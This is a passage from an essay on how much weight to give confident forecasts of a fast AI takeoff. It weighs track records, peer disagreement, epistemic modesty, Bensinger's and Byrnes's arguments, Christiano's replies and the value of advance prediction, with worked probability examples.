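Yudkowsky describes a case in which even a fuller track record would have misled people. He and his colleague Anna Salamon disagreed about how to teach people to ignore sunk costs, the time or money they have spent and can't recover. She wanted some volunteers to improvise a session and see what happened. He instead spent about two months helping to write a careful script, which failed. Yudkowsky notes that anyone judging by track records would have sided with him, because he then had the more impressive record in teaching rationality.

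One such case doesn't count for much, since a record only improves the odds of trusting the right person. And Yudkowsky changed his mind because of a result. He had seen Salamon turn out to be right after hearing his reasons, so he became reluctant to disagree with her once she had heard them. The more serious limitation is that the fourth premise holds only if accuracy on related predictions carries over to the disputed one.

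### What should an outsider believe?

None of this means an outsider should ignore a speaker with no track record. A simple model shows how far the outsider might move toward the speaker's view.

Suppose informed opinion leads the outsider to give a fast takeoff a 10% chance, and a speaker then says 95%. The outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that the speaker is reliable on such questions. If the speaker is reliable, the outsider should adopt the 95%. If not, the speaker's statement carries no information, and the outsider should stay at 10%. Weighting the two cases gives

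0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.185,

or 18.5%.

Suppose the speaker has a track record that is 20 times as likely for a reliable person as for an unreliable one. The odds that the speaker is reliable rise from 1:9 to 20:9, which is a probability of 69%. By coincidence, the outsider's probability of a fast takeoff also rises to about 69%. A record that favours reliability only 2:1 would raise the outsider's probability to about 25%, and one that favours it 8:1 would raise it to 50%. In the earlier example of two forecasters 20 points apart, reaching odds of 20:1 took about 33 independent questions on average.

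The model rests on several assumptions:

- Speakers are either fully reliable or useless. Real speakers fall in between, and a chronically overconfident one may still know something.
- The 10% doesn't already take account of the speaker's reasons. If informed people have heard those reasons and stayed at 10%, an outsider who moves to 18.5% is partly counting the same evidence twice.
- The record concerns questions similar enough to takeoff to bear on the speaker's reliability there.
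- The outsider can't assess the speaker's arguments directly.
- The boldness of the claim has no effect on how reliable the speaker seems.

The last assumption is the least realistic. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, the philosopher Adam Elga (2007) argues that hardly anyone deserves complete deference on every claim they might make. He would believe his weather forecaster if she were confident of snow, but would conclude that she was crazy if she were confident that it would rain eggplants.

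The model can include this effect. If 10% is a fair starting estimate, the probabilities that a reliable, better-informed speaker might reach must average 10%. The chance that such a speaker reaches 95% is then at most 0.10/0.95, or about 10.5%. Suppose half of all unreliable speakers would say 95%. An unreliable speaker is then nearly five times as likely to say it as a reliable one, so the chance that this speaker is reliable drops from 10% to about 2%. The outsider's probability of a fast takeoff rises only to 12%.

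| How strongly the record favours reliability | Outsider's probability, ignoring boldness | Outsider's probability, counting boldness against the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 18.5% | 12% |
| 2 to 1 | 25% | 14% |
| 20 to 1 | 69% | 37% |

The proportion of unreliable speakers who would say 95% is a guess. If it were no higher than the proportion of reliable speakers who would, the middle column would apply. In both columns, a speaker without a record raises the outsider's estimate somewhat, but nowhere near to 95%. That increase may still be enough to act on, since even a rise from 10% to 12% could justify a good deal of precaution if the event is a catastrophe.

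### Does disagreement itself call for less confidence?

Unlike the outsider, the speaker has worked through the arguments and found them convincing. The speaker also knows that other informed people have looked at much the same evidence and disagree. Philosophers have argued at length about whether this disagreement alone should lower the speaker's confidence.

According to the equal weight view, a person should give a peer's conclusion as much weight as their own. Elga, who defends the view, counts two people as peers if each, before thinking a question through, would expect the other to be just as likely to be right if they disagreed. Suppose two peers watch a close horse race, and one is confident that Horse A won while the other is equally confident that Horse B did. Elga thinks each should now consider the two answers equally likely.

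Elga argues from an imaginary track record. Suppose one of the friends favours their own judgement and stays 70% confident whenever they disagree. After a hundred disagreements, this friend would believe they had been right in about seventy and were clearly the better judge, although nobody had told them the result of a single race. Elga finds that absurd. A disagreement is no evidence that the other person has made the mistake without some independent reason to think oneself the better judge. A real track record is the most obvious such reason.

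The view seems to demand too much. Thoughtful people disagree about nearly every interesting question in politics and philosophy, so anyone who followed it might have to give up nearly all their convictions. Elga replies that people rarely count their opponents as peers in messy disputes like these. His example is Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. They also disagree about whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain dying infants, and what part rights play in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she doesn't think Beth is as likely as she is to be right about abortion.

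Elga argues that if Ann set the whole cluster of questions aside, she would have too little left to assess how good Beth's judgement is in general. Ann may know that Beth is good at mathematics, but Ann's opinion about whether mathematical ability makes people better at ethics is part of the ethical outlook she would be setting aside.

The dispute over takeoff is messy in the same way. Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about how inventions come to affect the economy and how far past trends can guide a forecast, so each could decline to treat the other as a peer about takeoff. Jotto999 and Bensinger disagree about whether skill at narrow forecasts matters for AGI, much as Ann and Beth may disagree about which abilities matter in ethics. A confident dissenter can therefore accept the equal weight view and barely change their mind. Elga insists that the view still requires much more deference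 than most people show, because many opponents share enough common ground to count as peers or nearly so. But where the disagreement is deepest, his view gives no definite answer. An outsider who has not taken sides on the related questions can't use Ann's reason for discounting Beth.

Kelly rejects the equal weight view because it makes the original evidence irrelevant. Suppose two peers study the same evidence about some hypothesis. One gives the hypothesis a probability of 80% and the other 20%, and the evidence supports 20%. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 50%. Kelly thinks the person who misread the evidence should move further than the person who read it correctly.

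He also describes two people who give a hypothesis 70% and 90% when their evidence supports only 30%. They meet and split the difference at 80%. According to the equal weight view, 80% is now reasonable for them to hold, although neither has any good evidence for it. The example should worry any small community whose members are all confident of the same thing.

Kelly's own view, the Total Evidence View, is that what a person should believe depends on both the original evidence and what other people have concluded from it. He imagines a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture and shows the proof to several colleagues, each of whom independently and mistakenly judges it unsound. She should still become less than certain, because she can't see from the outside that she is the one who got it right. The more independent peers there are, the more their opinion counts, until it can outweigh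 the original evidence almost completely. Their opinion counts for less if they have influenced one another.

Kelly's view lets a lone thinker who has read the evidence correctly keep more confidence than Elga's does when acknowledged peers disagree. But even on Kelly's view, someone who reaches 95% by flawless reasoning, and then learns that capable people have examined the same reasoning and still put the probability at a third, should end up below 95%. How far below depends on how strong the original argument was, which is what they disagree about.

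### Epistemic modesty and its critics

Lewis goes further than Elga. He argues that in almost every case people should believe what an idealized consensus of experts would believe, and give their own conviction no more weight than any one peer's. In his example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good at recognizing trees and have shared all their reasons. Adam gives an 80% chance that a certain tree is an oak, and Beatrice gives 40%. A bystander who knows nothing about trees would do best to say 60%. Lewis thinks Adam should do the same, because he has no better reason than the bystander to think that Beatrice is the one who is wrong.

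Averaging also cancels errors. In a simple model where people's guesses are centred on the truth and their errors are independent, the average of ten guesses has about a third of the typical error of a single guess, and the average of a hundred has a tenth.

One objection to modesty is that it seems to undermine itself. The equal weight view is a philosophical position, as Weatherson observes, and philosophers disagree about it. Lewis admits that only a minority of the relevant experts accept views like his, so a modest person should apparently stop being modest. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, accepts that a rule of giving ground on every subject can lead to incoherent advice, and recommends giving ground on many subjects but not on how to handle disagreement. Lewis makes a similar exception and calls it inelegant. A rule can still be useful for disagreements about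 trees or inflation even if it can't be used to justify itself, though the exception looks like special pleading.

A more practical worry is that nobody would discover anything if everyone deferred. Lewis answers by separating two probabilities. A researcher can say that a claim is 80% likely "by my lights" and 60% likely all things considered, once other people's views are included. The first figure is more useful to publish, because it lets others combine opinions without counting anybody's twice. This distinction would make the dispute over track records much less heated. Someone who says that a fast takeoff is 95% likely by their own lights, and 40% likely all things considered, is contributing a model and has little need of a track record to justify it. The demand for one still applies fully to someone who puts both figures at 95%.

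In *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky objects that modesty requires people to ignore evidence about themselves. He has studied the research on bias, practised techniques for correcting it and watched other people fail to do so. He argues that a good reasoner should take this into account, and not treat themselves merely as one more person who thinks their own methods are good. A superintelligent AI that followed the modest rule would have to conclude that it was probably a psychiatric patient, because most beings who have thought themselves far more intelligent than humans were psychiatric patients.

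Yudkowsky also asks why modest people don't believe in God, when most of humanity does. Lewis answers that he gives theism a 10% chance, because believers have not reached their belief independently and better-informed people tend to be atheists. But this answer requires judgement about whose opinion counts. On LessWrong, where Lewis also posted his essay as Thrasymachus, a commenter warned readers not to assume that Yudkowsky was attacking only this strong version of modesty.

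The psychiatric example shows that people may consider narrower groups than the broadest one they belong to, but it doesn't show that a particular person belongs to a better group. Knowing the research on bias is a reason to expect accuracy only if people who know it are more accurate, and somebody would have to check that. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2017) makes much the same point about the book, arguing that people who claim to detect problems that others have missed should have decent evidence that they are above average. Yudkowsky himself warns, in *Living in an inadequate world*, that sloppy thinkers who look for incompetence among experts will detect it "every time you go looking for it, whether or not it's there".

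Yudkowsky also says that he would take modesty very seriously if he saw its advocates outperform him and others. He is asking for a track record, though for a method rather than a person. One reader applied the same demand to him and suggested that he enter a forecasting tournament to show that his own approach was better. Another replied that people can study superforecasters without being superforecasters themselves. That reply is incomplete, because Yudkowsky not only recommends a method but also expects to do better than people who haven't made similar efforts.

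### Which majority?

Every version of the argument compares the dissenter with some group, and the choice of group can reverse the conclusion. Lewis gives the example of someone in the early 1940s asking whether anyone would soon build explosives many orders of magnitude more powerful than those in use. Experts on explosives would generally have said no, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, would have said yes. Anyone who treated the explosives experts as the majority would have considered the physicists contrarians who needed to prove themselves.

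Lewis suggests asking whether members of one group came to agree with the other after talking to them, or what a third party with access to both decided to do. The American and German governments both acted as though the physicists might be right. But Lewis concedes that answering such questions starts to resemble forming one's own view of the subject, which modesty was supposed to make unnecessary. A person in 1940 already had to know something about where the energy might come from to see that the question was one for physicists.

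The same difficulty arises with forecasts of the risk from AI. In 2022 a commenter pointed out that estimates above 25% for the chance of human extinction were not unusual at the institute Yudkowsky co-founded. Jotto999 asked what that showed, since people's forecasts matter only if they are well calibrated, and preferred to compare Yudkowsky with forecasters who had good scored records. Most of them gave less than 25% for extinction by, say, 2200. Jotto999 thought the odds implied by estimates near 99% were about 1,000 times too high, which is roughly the difference in odds between 10% and 99%.

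Whichever group we treat as the majority, the choice favours one side in advance. Choosing scored forecasters assumes that scored forecasting is the relevant skill. If we choose the staff of an institute devoted to AI risk, we get people who probably joined because they were worried about it. Lewis sees the same selection effect among philosophers of religion, most of whom believe in God.

If the outsider starts from Christiano's one chance in three instead of 10%, and again gives the speaker a 10% chance of being reliable, the outsider ends up at 39.5% instead of 18.5%, ignoring boldness in both cases. An outsider who started from 10% would need a record favouring the speaker's reliability nearly 5 to 1 to reach 39.5%. An outsider who picks the group only after learning what its members believe can therefore make a speaker with no record look about as credible as one with a fairly good record.

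## Can one be sure of an outcome without being able to forecast the steps to it?

The outsider in the models above couldn't assess the speaker's arguments and so had to judge the speaker. Bensinger thinks the argument for a fast takeoff is simple enough for people to assess it themselves. He also puts a high probability on a fast takeoff, and he says he didn't base this on knowing how to build AGI. If he is right, people can judge the forecast by checking the argument and don't need a record of benchmark forecasts.

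### Bensinger's argument

In the comments on Jotto999's post, Bensinger argued from the premise that an invention begins to work at some definite time. For AGI that time was still ahead in 2022, since nobody had built even a baby version of it. He added that humans are bad at science and engineering, and that intelligence is what allows them to invent things at all. He expects the first AGIs to be far more intelligent than people, for roughly the same reason that the first aeroplanes, which engineers designed to carry loads, could carry more than any bird. The AGIs would then invent other things, each of which would also begin to work at a definite time.

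None of this lets anyone predict when a particular narrow advance will come. Bensinger asked what forecasts about narrow AI someone is supposed to make just because they don't think GPT-3, a 2020 language model, is an AGI. He described Yudkowsky's picture of AI as "one damned thing after another", with AGI as another development not necessarily connected to the earlier ones. If that picture is right, correctly predicting four narrow advances is little evidence that someone can predict a fifth of a different kind, and even less that they can predict AGI.

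### Does AGI begin to work on a particular day?

Christiano's objection that a slightly worse machine comes first applies directly to this premise. One reader of the 2021 debate thought he and Yudkowsky were talking past each other, because a continuous process can still have a sharp transition. Water on a steady flame gets hotter until it boils, and then it turns to steam without getting any hotter. The reader suggested a simple model of AI along the same lines. Let Q be the quality of AI, H the rate at which people improve it, and R how efficiently AI improves itself. Then

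dQ/dt = H + RQ.

While Q is small, people do nearly all the work and Q rises in a straight line. Once RQ exceeds H, AI does most of the work and Q grows exponentially.

The model changes regime sharply, but nothing in it has to happen fast. If Q starts at zero, then Q = (H/R)(e^(Rt) − 1), and AI overtakes people as the main source of progress after 0.69/R years. Suppose that takes 14 years. Q then needs another eight years to double, and later doublings take close to 14 years each. Christiano made this point in his answer, arguing that when AI takes over the work of improving AI, it should be improving itself about as fast as people had been, because if it were much faster it would have taken over sooner. In his more elaborate model, efficiency doubles about once a year while people do the work and every six months once AI does most of it. After that, each doubling takes less time than the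 one before.

So "it begins to work at a definite time" doesn't by itself imply a fast takeoff. The argument also needs some ingredient that contributes almost nothing until it is complete.

### Byrnes's missing ingredient

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes believes that language models will never become AGI, whatever developers add to them, and that somebody will eventually find a very different learning algorithm, similar to the one in the human cortex. He cites the brain as proof that such an algorithm exists. The genome that specifies the brain is small, evolution had little time to change the brain after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, and humans used that same design to invent farming, computers and rockets. He concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that researchers haven't found.

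He guesses that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, developers will need between 0 and 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence, and that this will take two years at most. He contrasts that research estimate with the millions of person-years in the *AI 2027* scenario. He thinks one gaming graphics card might be enough to train a system with human-level ability. Unlike Yudkowsky, he doesn't rely on AI improving itself. He is much vaguer about when this will start ("probably 5 to 25 years", and "who knows").

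Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could make a lot of money, though he lists exceptions such as wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and arguably nuclear chain reactions. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859 despite a million-dollar prize, and suggests that the proof might look elegant in hindsight. He uses these examples to argue that a valuable idea can be simple and still take a very long time to find.

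Byrnes offers less support for his claim that language models are a dead end. He says that they get their power from imitating human writing, which naturally limits them to existing human knowledge. One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* doubted this, because developers also train the models by rewarding answers that a computer can check, and such training might teach them to solve problems that no person can. Byrnes doesn't expect such training to be enough, but he declines to argue the point in the post.

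The premise that nothing like AGI exists yet is also harder to assess now than when Bensinger stated it, partly because people test it in different ways. In 2022 almost anyone could see that GPT-3 wasn't an AGI. Byrnes's test in 2025 was whether an AI could, without human help, write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue. One participant in the dialogue *Do confident short timelines make sense?* uses a different test and denies that language models can originate ideas. Thane Ruthenis, commenting on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), was "more sure of LLMs not scaling to AGI than ever", but still gave about a 20% chance that language models would transform or destroy the world.

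*Beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026), a forum member's regular statement of their views, still predicts that a new design will be necessary but now expects language models to speed up the search for it. Byrnes had considered this possibility and wasn't sure he cared, since his concern is what happens after the new design arrives. But the possibility matters to the dispute with Christiano, because if language models do much of the searching, AI will already have changed research a good deal before the sudden step, as Christiano expects.

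### How far above people would the first AGI be?

Few people in this debate deny that something could be much better at science than we are. Byrnes says it could have more neurons, greater speed, more curiosity, less interest in status, and copies that share what they learn. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who disagrees with most of the post, agrees with him on this. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains that there is little room above human ability when a task is very easy, like noughts and crosses, or so hard that no amount of intelligence helps much. But Bensinger's argument only requires that there be room for improvement in many important fields, and there probably is.

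It is less clear that the first AGI would use all of that room at once. The aeroplane is an awkward example because the Wright brothers' first flight, in 1903, lasted 12 seconds. It lifted a man, which no bird could do, but a migrating goose could fly much further. The AI's margin would also have to be enormous. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a critique of the fast view, defines the disputed event as a leap from the ability of one person to that of a whole civilization within days or hours.

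Greenblatt mainly objects to Byrnes that developers will have a weaker version of the new algorithm before a complete one. They could combine the weaker version with language models and run the combined system on an enormous cluster of chips. He expects such a system to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card.

Byrnes points to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. He argues that getting it to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, and getting it far beyond that took very little more. Greenblatt replies that Go and chess programs in general took many years to pass through the human range. For a program like AlphaZero, he estimates that going from a skilled player to far above the best human would take 30 to 300 times as much computation. He puts this gap at about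 5.5 standard deviations of human ability, with each tenfold increase in computation adding 2 to 4. For AI that is catching up with top human experts, he expects each tenfold increase to add only about 1.2. If that rate held across the whole gap, closing it would take nearly 40,000 times as much computation.

Another commenter argued from evolution. Natural selection keeps a change only if it is useful at the time, so the brain is probably the result of many separately useful innovations. If there are 20 of them, researchers might find a few, build a mediocre AGI and then spend years looking for the rest. Someone else replied that order matters. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder engines, but a person copying a modern one piece by piece may find that nothing works until the last piece is in place. Byrnes answered that an AI missing those pieces couldn't do anything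 impressive, so the years of work would come before anyone took notice. He can't think of an obstacle that would let the new AI look impressive but still keep it from superintelligence for long. In a 2026 follow-up, he said he stood by the post.

None of this settles how many person-years the last stretch takes. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* complained that its controversial claims, such as a small and little-known group suddenly reaching the frontier, rest only on Byrnes's intuition. Intuition may well be the best anyone can do here, but anyone who accepts "0 to 30 person-years" is relying on Byrnes's judgement, so it is fair to ask how well he has judged such quantities before. Readers can assess Bensinger's outline without a track record only because it leaves the quantities out.

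### From the premises to 95%

A conclusion that needs several premises to be true can be doubtful even when each premise is likely. If each of Bensinger's four premises has a 90% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 66%. For that chance to reach 95%, each premise would need to be nearly 99% likely.

A fast takeoff could also come about in some other way, of course. Yudkowsky relied on this in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, an essay from his 2008 debate with Hanson. He gave three short arguments, any one of which might be enough:

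- Computers that get faster every year will get faster still once computers are doing the research.
- People are so similar to chimpanzees, and so much more powerful, that small improvements in design must pay off steeply.
- Human brains are only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and an AI might suddenly acquire a thousand times as much hardware.

If the three arguments for a fast takeoff each had an independent 63% chance of being right, the chance that at least one was right would be 95%. But they are not independent, because all three fail if Christiano is right that weaker systems will use up the easy gains first. One commenter felt that Yudkowsky kept showing that a sudden takeoff was possible but writing as though he had shown it was inevitable.

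In the same essay, Yudkowsky described an "antiprediction", a claim that sounds bold only because people pay too much attention to a tiny part of the possibilities. An Australian interviewed about a new lottery put his chance of winning at fifty-fifty because "either I win or I don't". Predicting that he won't win takes no special insight. Yudkowsky thought that predicting a takeoff in under a week was similar. A processor running at two billion steps a second takes about 10^15 steps in a week and 10^19 in a century and a half. He considered the range between those figures narrow on a scale that runs from the shortest meaningful time in physics to the age of the universe, so a takeoff should take either less than a week or more than a century and a half.

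He called this a "pretty naive version" of the argument, and it is. The scale covers about 61 powers of ten, and four of them make up only 7% of it. But more than half of the scale consists of durations shorter than one processor step, in which no AI can do anything. On a scale from an hour to a thousand years, a week to a century takes up 54%, and everything under a week takes up 32%. Nobody can look up the right scale for takeoff the way a lottery player can look up the number of combinations.

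Yudkowsky also tests his own confidence by asking how indignant he would feel if he turned out to be wrong. As a fairly mild example, he imagined waking up to find banks charging negative interest on loans. A reader replied, with a link to the *New York Times*, that banks had already done this, at least briefly.

### Ice, chess, shares and rockets

People who defend confidence without a track record often point to cases where everybody is confident without one. The introduction to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives a good example, which Quirk quotes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* Nobody can calculate where each molecule of an ice cube will be ten minutes after it falls into a glass of hot water, but the cube will almost certainly melt. The molecules have vastly more ways to end up as water than as ice, so uncertainty about each one hardly affects the result.

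Someone who predicts that ice will melt in hot water may never have made a scored forecast. They don't need to, because they can rely on thermodynamics, which has passed many tests, and on the ordinary experience of seeing ice melt. Forecasters of AI takeoff have no such record to rely on, and nobody has shown that nearly all paths to AGI end in a sudden jump.

Chess is similar. Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* uses the former world champion Garry Kasparov, and If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* uses the program Stockfish. Anyone who could predict all of Stockfish's moves would have to play at least as well as Stockfish, but a complete beginner can predict that it will win. The confidence comes from a rating system. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the standard formula for the stronger player's expected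 score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A grandmaster rated 2600 should score 0.9999 against a novice rated 1000. Chess players have tested such ratings over an enormous number of games, and someone who has never predicted a single game can rely on them.

A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* noticed that an observer must also know what the player wants. Knowing the probability of each of Kasparov's moves isn't enough without knowing that he is trying to win, whereas for a ball in a pinball machine the probabilities at each turn are all there is to know. The bigger problem is that the chess example gives us reason to think that a superintelligence with a goal would usually get its way against people, not that one will arrive suddenly.

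Van Nostrand's example of the investor who knows that a share is overpriced has weaker support. If a rule about expensive shares has a good record over hundreds of companies, the investor can be fairly confident about a large basket of them, but should be less sure about one company. Takeoff is also a single case. An investor who gives no date can also keep saying "it will fall eventually" indefinitely. The takeoff forecast is better in this respect, because a slow takeoff would refute it whenever it happened.

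The person who bet on computers over rockets in 1970 had a trend to rely on. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, had observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year, while the physics of chemical fuel limited what rockets could lift. But we remember this bet because it was right. Someone predicting lunar cities could also have pointed to an impressive trend, since astronauts had landed on the Moon the year before.

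A participant in the 2021 takeoff discussion who mostly shared Yudkowsky's outlook gave a better example. In the 1960s, economists had fitted a curve to past data that showed unemployment falling as inflation rose. In 1967 and 1968, Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps each argued from theory that this relationship would break down, and in the recession of 1973 to 1975 it did. A causal theory beat the extrapolation of a trend, much as Yudkowsky expects to happen with AI. But Friedman and Phelps's theory predicted different government statistics from its rival, and events tested it within a decade. Christiano was asking Yudkowsky for a testable prediction of this kind.

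### Christiano's reply

Christiano accepted that he and Yudkowsky might agree about everything until AGI, but he objected to Yudkowsky claiming an advantage in the meantime. Yudkowsky had written that the sort of person who finds Christiano's essay convincing "gets caught flatfooted" by AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Christiano argued that if Yudkowsky's view makes such events less surprising, it must also make some future events less surprising, and Yudkowsky should be able to say which. And if they agree about the next five years, Yudkowsky can't say afterwards that those years went the way he said they would.

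Anyone who counts past surprises as evidence for their view usually has to predict more of them. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Yudkowsky's view gives a 20% chance of an AlphaGo-sized surprise in any year, and Christiano's gives 5%. When such a surprise happens, it favours Yudkowsky's view 4 to 1. The same percentages also imply a 67% chance of at least one more in the next five years on Yudkowsky's view, and 23% on Christiano's. Yudkowsky can't count the past surprise as 4 to 1 evidence for his view and also put the chance of another at 23%, unless he has a reason to think such surprises have ended. If five years pass without one, the odds on his view should fall by more than half.

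Yudkowsky replied that progress looks smooth only in hindsight, once somebody has found a measure that makes it look that way. Christiano answered that this view also implies forecasts. Whenever a gradualist names a measure in advance, Yudkowsky should give a lower probability than the gradualist does that it will stay smooth. Christiano listed many measures, from benchmark scores to AI companies' profits, and offered to bet on any of them. He also objected that saying a forecasting method doesn't work means little unless one names a method that works better and is willing to compare the two.

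Christiano's view of AGI depends on beliefs about how technology develops. Those beliefs also bear on the next few years, so events in that time could show that he is wrong. Christiano said that if Yudkowsky's view has no bearing on any near-term question where the two disagree, "that seems like an important asymmetry".

To Bensinger, Christiano is the one who seems to need a deep insight into intelligence, because he expects trends to hold for decades and through the invention of AGI. Bensinger suspected him of assuming that where he knows of nothing, there is nothing to know. He has a point, since a person can be excellent at extending this year's trends without knowing whether they will survive AGI. But Christiano gave a slow takeoff odds of only two to one, which need much less support than odds of nineteen to one. He also said that he wasn't an exceptional forecaster, only that Yudkowsky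 was a mediocre and overconfident one.

### When both sides expect the same thing

Bayes' rule in odds form makes Christiano's point exact. For any piece of evidence E,

new odds = old odds × P(E if fast) / P(E if slow).

This fraction, the likelihood ratio, equals 1 when both views give E the same probability, as it did for questions on which forecasters A and B agreed.

Suppose an outsider starts with a 10% probability of a fast takeoff, and that each year for ten years a trend in AI either continues or breaks. If the fast and slow views both give the trend an 80% chance of continuing each year, the results don't change the outsider's 10%. If instead the fast view gives 75% and the slow view 85%, each year the trend continues multiplies the odds of a fast takeoff by 0.88, and each break multiplies them by 1.67.

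| What the trend does in ten years | Fast takeoff, if both views gave 80% | Fast takeoff, if the views gave 75% and 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Continues every year | 10% | 3% |
| Continues in seven years, breaks in three | 10% | 18% |

If Yudkowsky expects business as usual until shortly before the end, then ten ordinary years are not evidence against him, and critics who object that nothing has exploded yet are mistaken. But he can't count those years in his favour either, and neither can Christiano if Yudkowsky expected the same things.

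A rival who makes distinctive near-term forecasts gains an advantage only if they come true. Over the decade in the table, the slow view can earn real support in the right-hand column, while a fast view that agrees with it about everything before AGI can neither gain nor lose support.

However, professing ignorance differs from agreeing. Yudkowsky often says that the future is hard to predict and that he would not be surprised either way. Suppose a gradualist puts 60% on next year's benchmark score falling within a ten-point range, and someone who thinks AI is unpredictable puts 20% on it. A score inside the range favours the gradualist 3 to 1, and a score outside it favours the other person 2 to 1. Claiming that nobody can predict something is therefore also a forecast, and it becomes less credible whenever somebody predicts the result correctly.

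Yudkowsky has accepted that at least one result was more likely on a rival view than on his own. In late 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked him whether GPT-3 was evidence for Christiano's view. Yudkowsky said it was some evidence for Dario Amodei's view, which seemed to him close to Christiano's. In an earlier exchange about AI safety, Yudkowsky (2016) worried about whether he and the other person could test their disagreement before the "mission-critical stage". The possibility that they couldn't is a good reason to prepare for a fast takeoff without waiting for proof, but it doesn't make a fast takeoff more probable.

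### Fifty tasks

Bensinger conceded that Yudkowsky's view should have some observable consequences before AGI. He imagined a set of 50 tasks for AI and thought Yudkowsky would expect everyone to be relatively poor at predicting performance on them over the next five years. Yudkowsky would also expect more sudden jumps than Christiano would. Bensinger thought the difference should become clearer over longer periods.

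Grading this requires a definition of a jump. Christiano had passed on a workable suggestion, which was to count the quantities that have a year with four times as much change as any previous year. Counting jumps across the tasks would be a much better test than any single bet. If the jumpy view expects a jump in 30% of the tasks and the gradual view in 10%, and the tasks are independent, then 15 jumps would favour the jumpy view by about 2,000 to 1, ten would favour it by only 2.5 to 1, and five would count against it by more than 300 to 1.

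However, the tasks would be no more independent than benchmark scores are. With a correlation of 0.2 between them, 50 tasks would provide less evidence than five independent ones, and the ratio of 2,000 to 1 would shrink to about 2 to 1. Choosing tasks that depend on different companies and methods would help.

Bensinger's other measure, how badly everyone forecasts, is harder to use. Overconfidence is common whatever the subject, so both sides should expect poor forecasts. Poor forecasts about AI would favour Yudkowsky only if they were clearly worse than forecasts on comparable questions about, say, batteries or crop yields.

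The portfolio is also in tension with Bensinger's original argument. If AGI has no necessary connection to earlier advances, 15 jumps on narrow tasks could win Yudkowsky the test but would be little evidence for a jump at AGI or a fast takeoff. If the connection is close enough for those jumps to count in his favour, then five years of smooth progress should count against him, and skill at forecasting narrow AI is relevant to takeoff after all.

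## Why should forecasts made in advance count for more than explanations of the past?

Yudkowsky has put few forecasts on record, but he thinks his view explains human evolution, AlphaGo and much else in the past better than rival views do. People who ask for a track record give such explanations much less weight than forecasts. Philosophers have argued since at least the 1840s about whether forecasts deserve more weight, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018). William Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts something surprising must be true. John Stuart Mill answered that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar" but should not impress scientists.

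Philosophers say a theorist accommodates a fact by designing a theory to fit it, and predicts a fact if the theory implies it without being designed to. *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (2026) starts from Roger White's version of this distinction because philosophers on both sides can accept it. On this definition, a theorist can "predict" a fact that was already known. For example, general relativity implied an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had long known about, but according to the philosopher Elie Zahar, Einstein didn't use it to construct the theory.

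### A hundred coin tosses

Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, compares two people. One watches 99 tosses of an ordinary coin, writes down the results and adds a prediction that the 100th toss will be heads. The other writes down all 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 are correct. The lists and the tosses are the same in both cases, but the people Maher spoke to thought the last prediction had about an even chance of being right in the first case and was almost certain to be right in the second.

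Correctly predicting 99 coin tosses is strong evidence that a person can foresee them, because someone who was only guessing would succeed about once in 6 × 10^29 attempts. Even if an observer initially put the chance that this person could foresee coin tosses at one in a trillion trillion, the odds would now be about 600,000 to 1 in favour. Copying down 99 known results takes no such ability, so it gives the observer no reason to trust the person's forecast of the 100th.

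Maher also proves that, under normal conditions, correct predictions make it more likely that a method is reliable, and so that its remaining predictions are true. For simplicity, the proof assumes that a method is either perfectly reliable or no better than chance. The result does not hold if the observer is already certain about the method. If we know that somebody is guessing coin tosses, their 100th guess still has a 50% chance of being right, even after 99 correct ones. Advance predictions therefore help an observer who is unsure of the method, like the outsider who gave an unfamiliar speaker a 10% chance of being reliable.

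Maher thinks real scientists reason this way too. In 1871 the chemist Dmitri Mendeleyev arranged 62 elements in a table, left gaps in it and described three elements that should fill them. Chemists were sceptical until the discovery of gallium and then scandium, which matched two of his descriptions. Britain's Royal Society gave him a medal in 1882, four years before anyone found the third. Adding two elements to 62 is too small a change in the evidence to explain why chemists changed their minds, so Maher concludes that they had come to trust the method of looking for patterns. They had thought little of it before. When John Newlands presented an arrangement of the elements in 1866, somebody asked whether he had tried alphabetical order. But historians still disagree about the case, and Eric Scerri and John Worrall dispute that the timing of the discoveries mattered.

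The philosopher Marc Lange altered the example so that the first 99 tosses alternate strictly between tails and heads. In his version, we trust both people about equally when they say the alternation will continue, because we can see the pattern ourselves. In the original example the tosses looked random, and only the predictor's success suggested a hidden pattern. So a listener who can see how the known facts bear on the disputed one needs advance predictions less. Bensinger thinks the case for a fast takeoff is like this, but Christiano draws a different conclusion from the same facts.

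### Fitting the past too closely

People also see patterns that aren't there. The philosophers Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, argue that this danger makes prediction valuable. Measurements contain random errors, so a curve that passes through every point fits the errors as well as the underlying pattern. Such a curve is overfitted and tends to predict new points badly.

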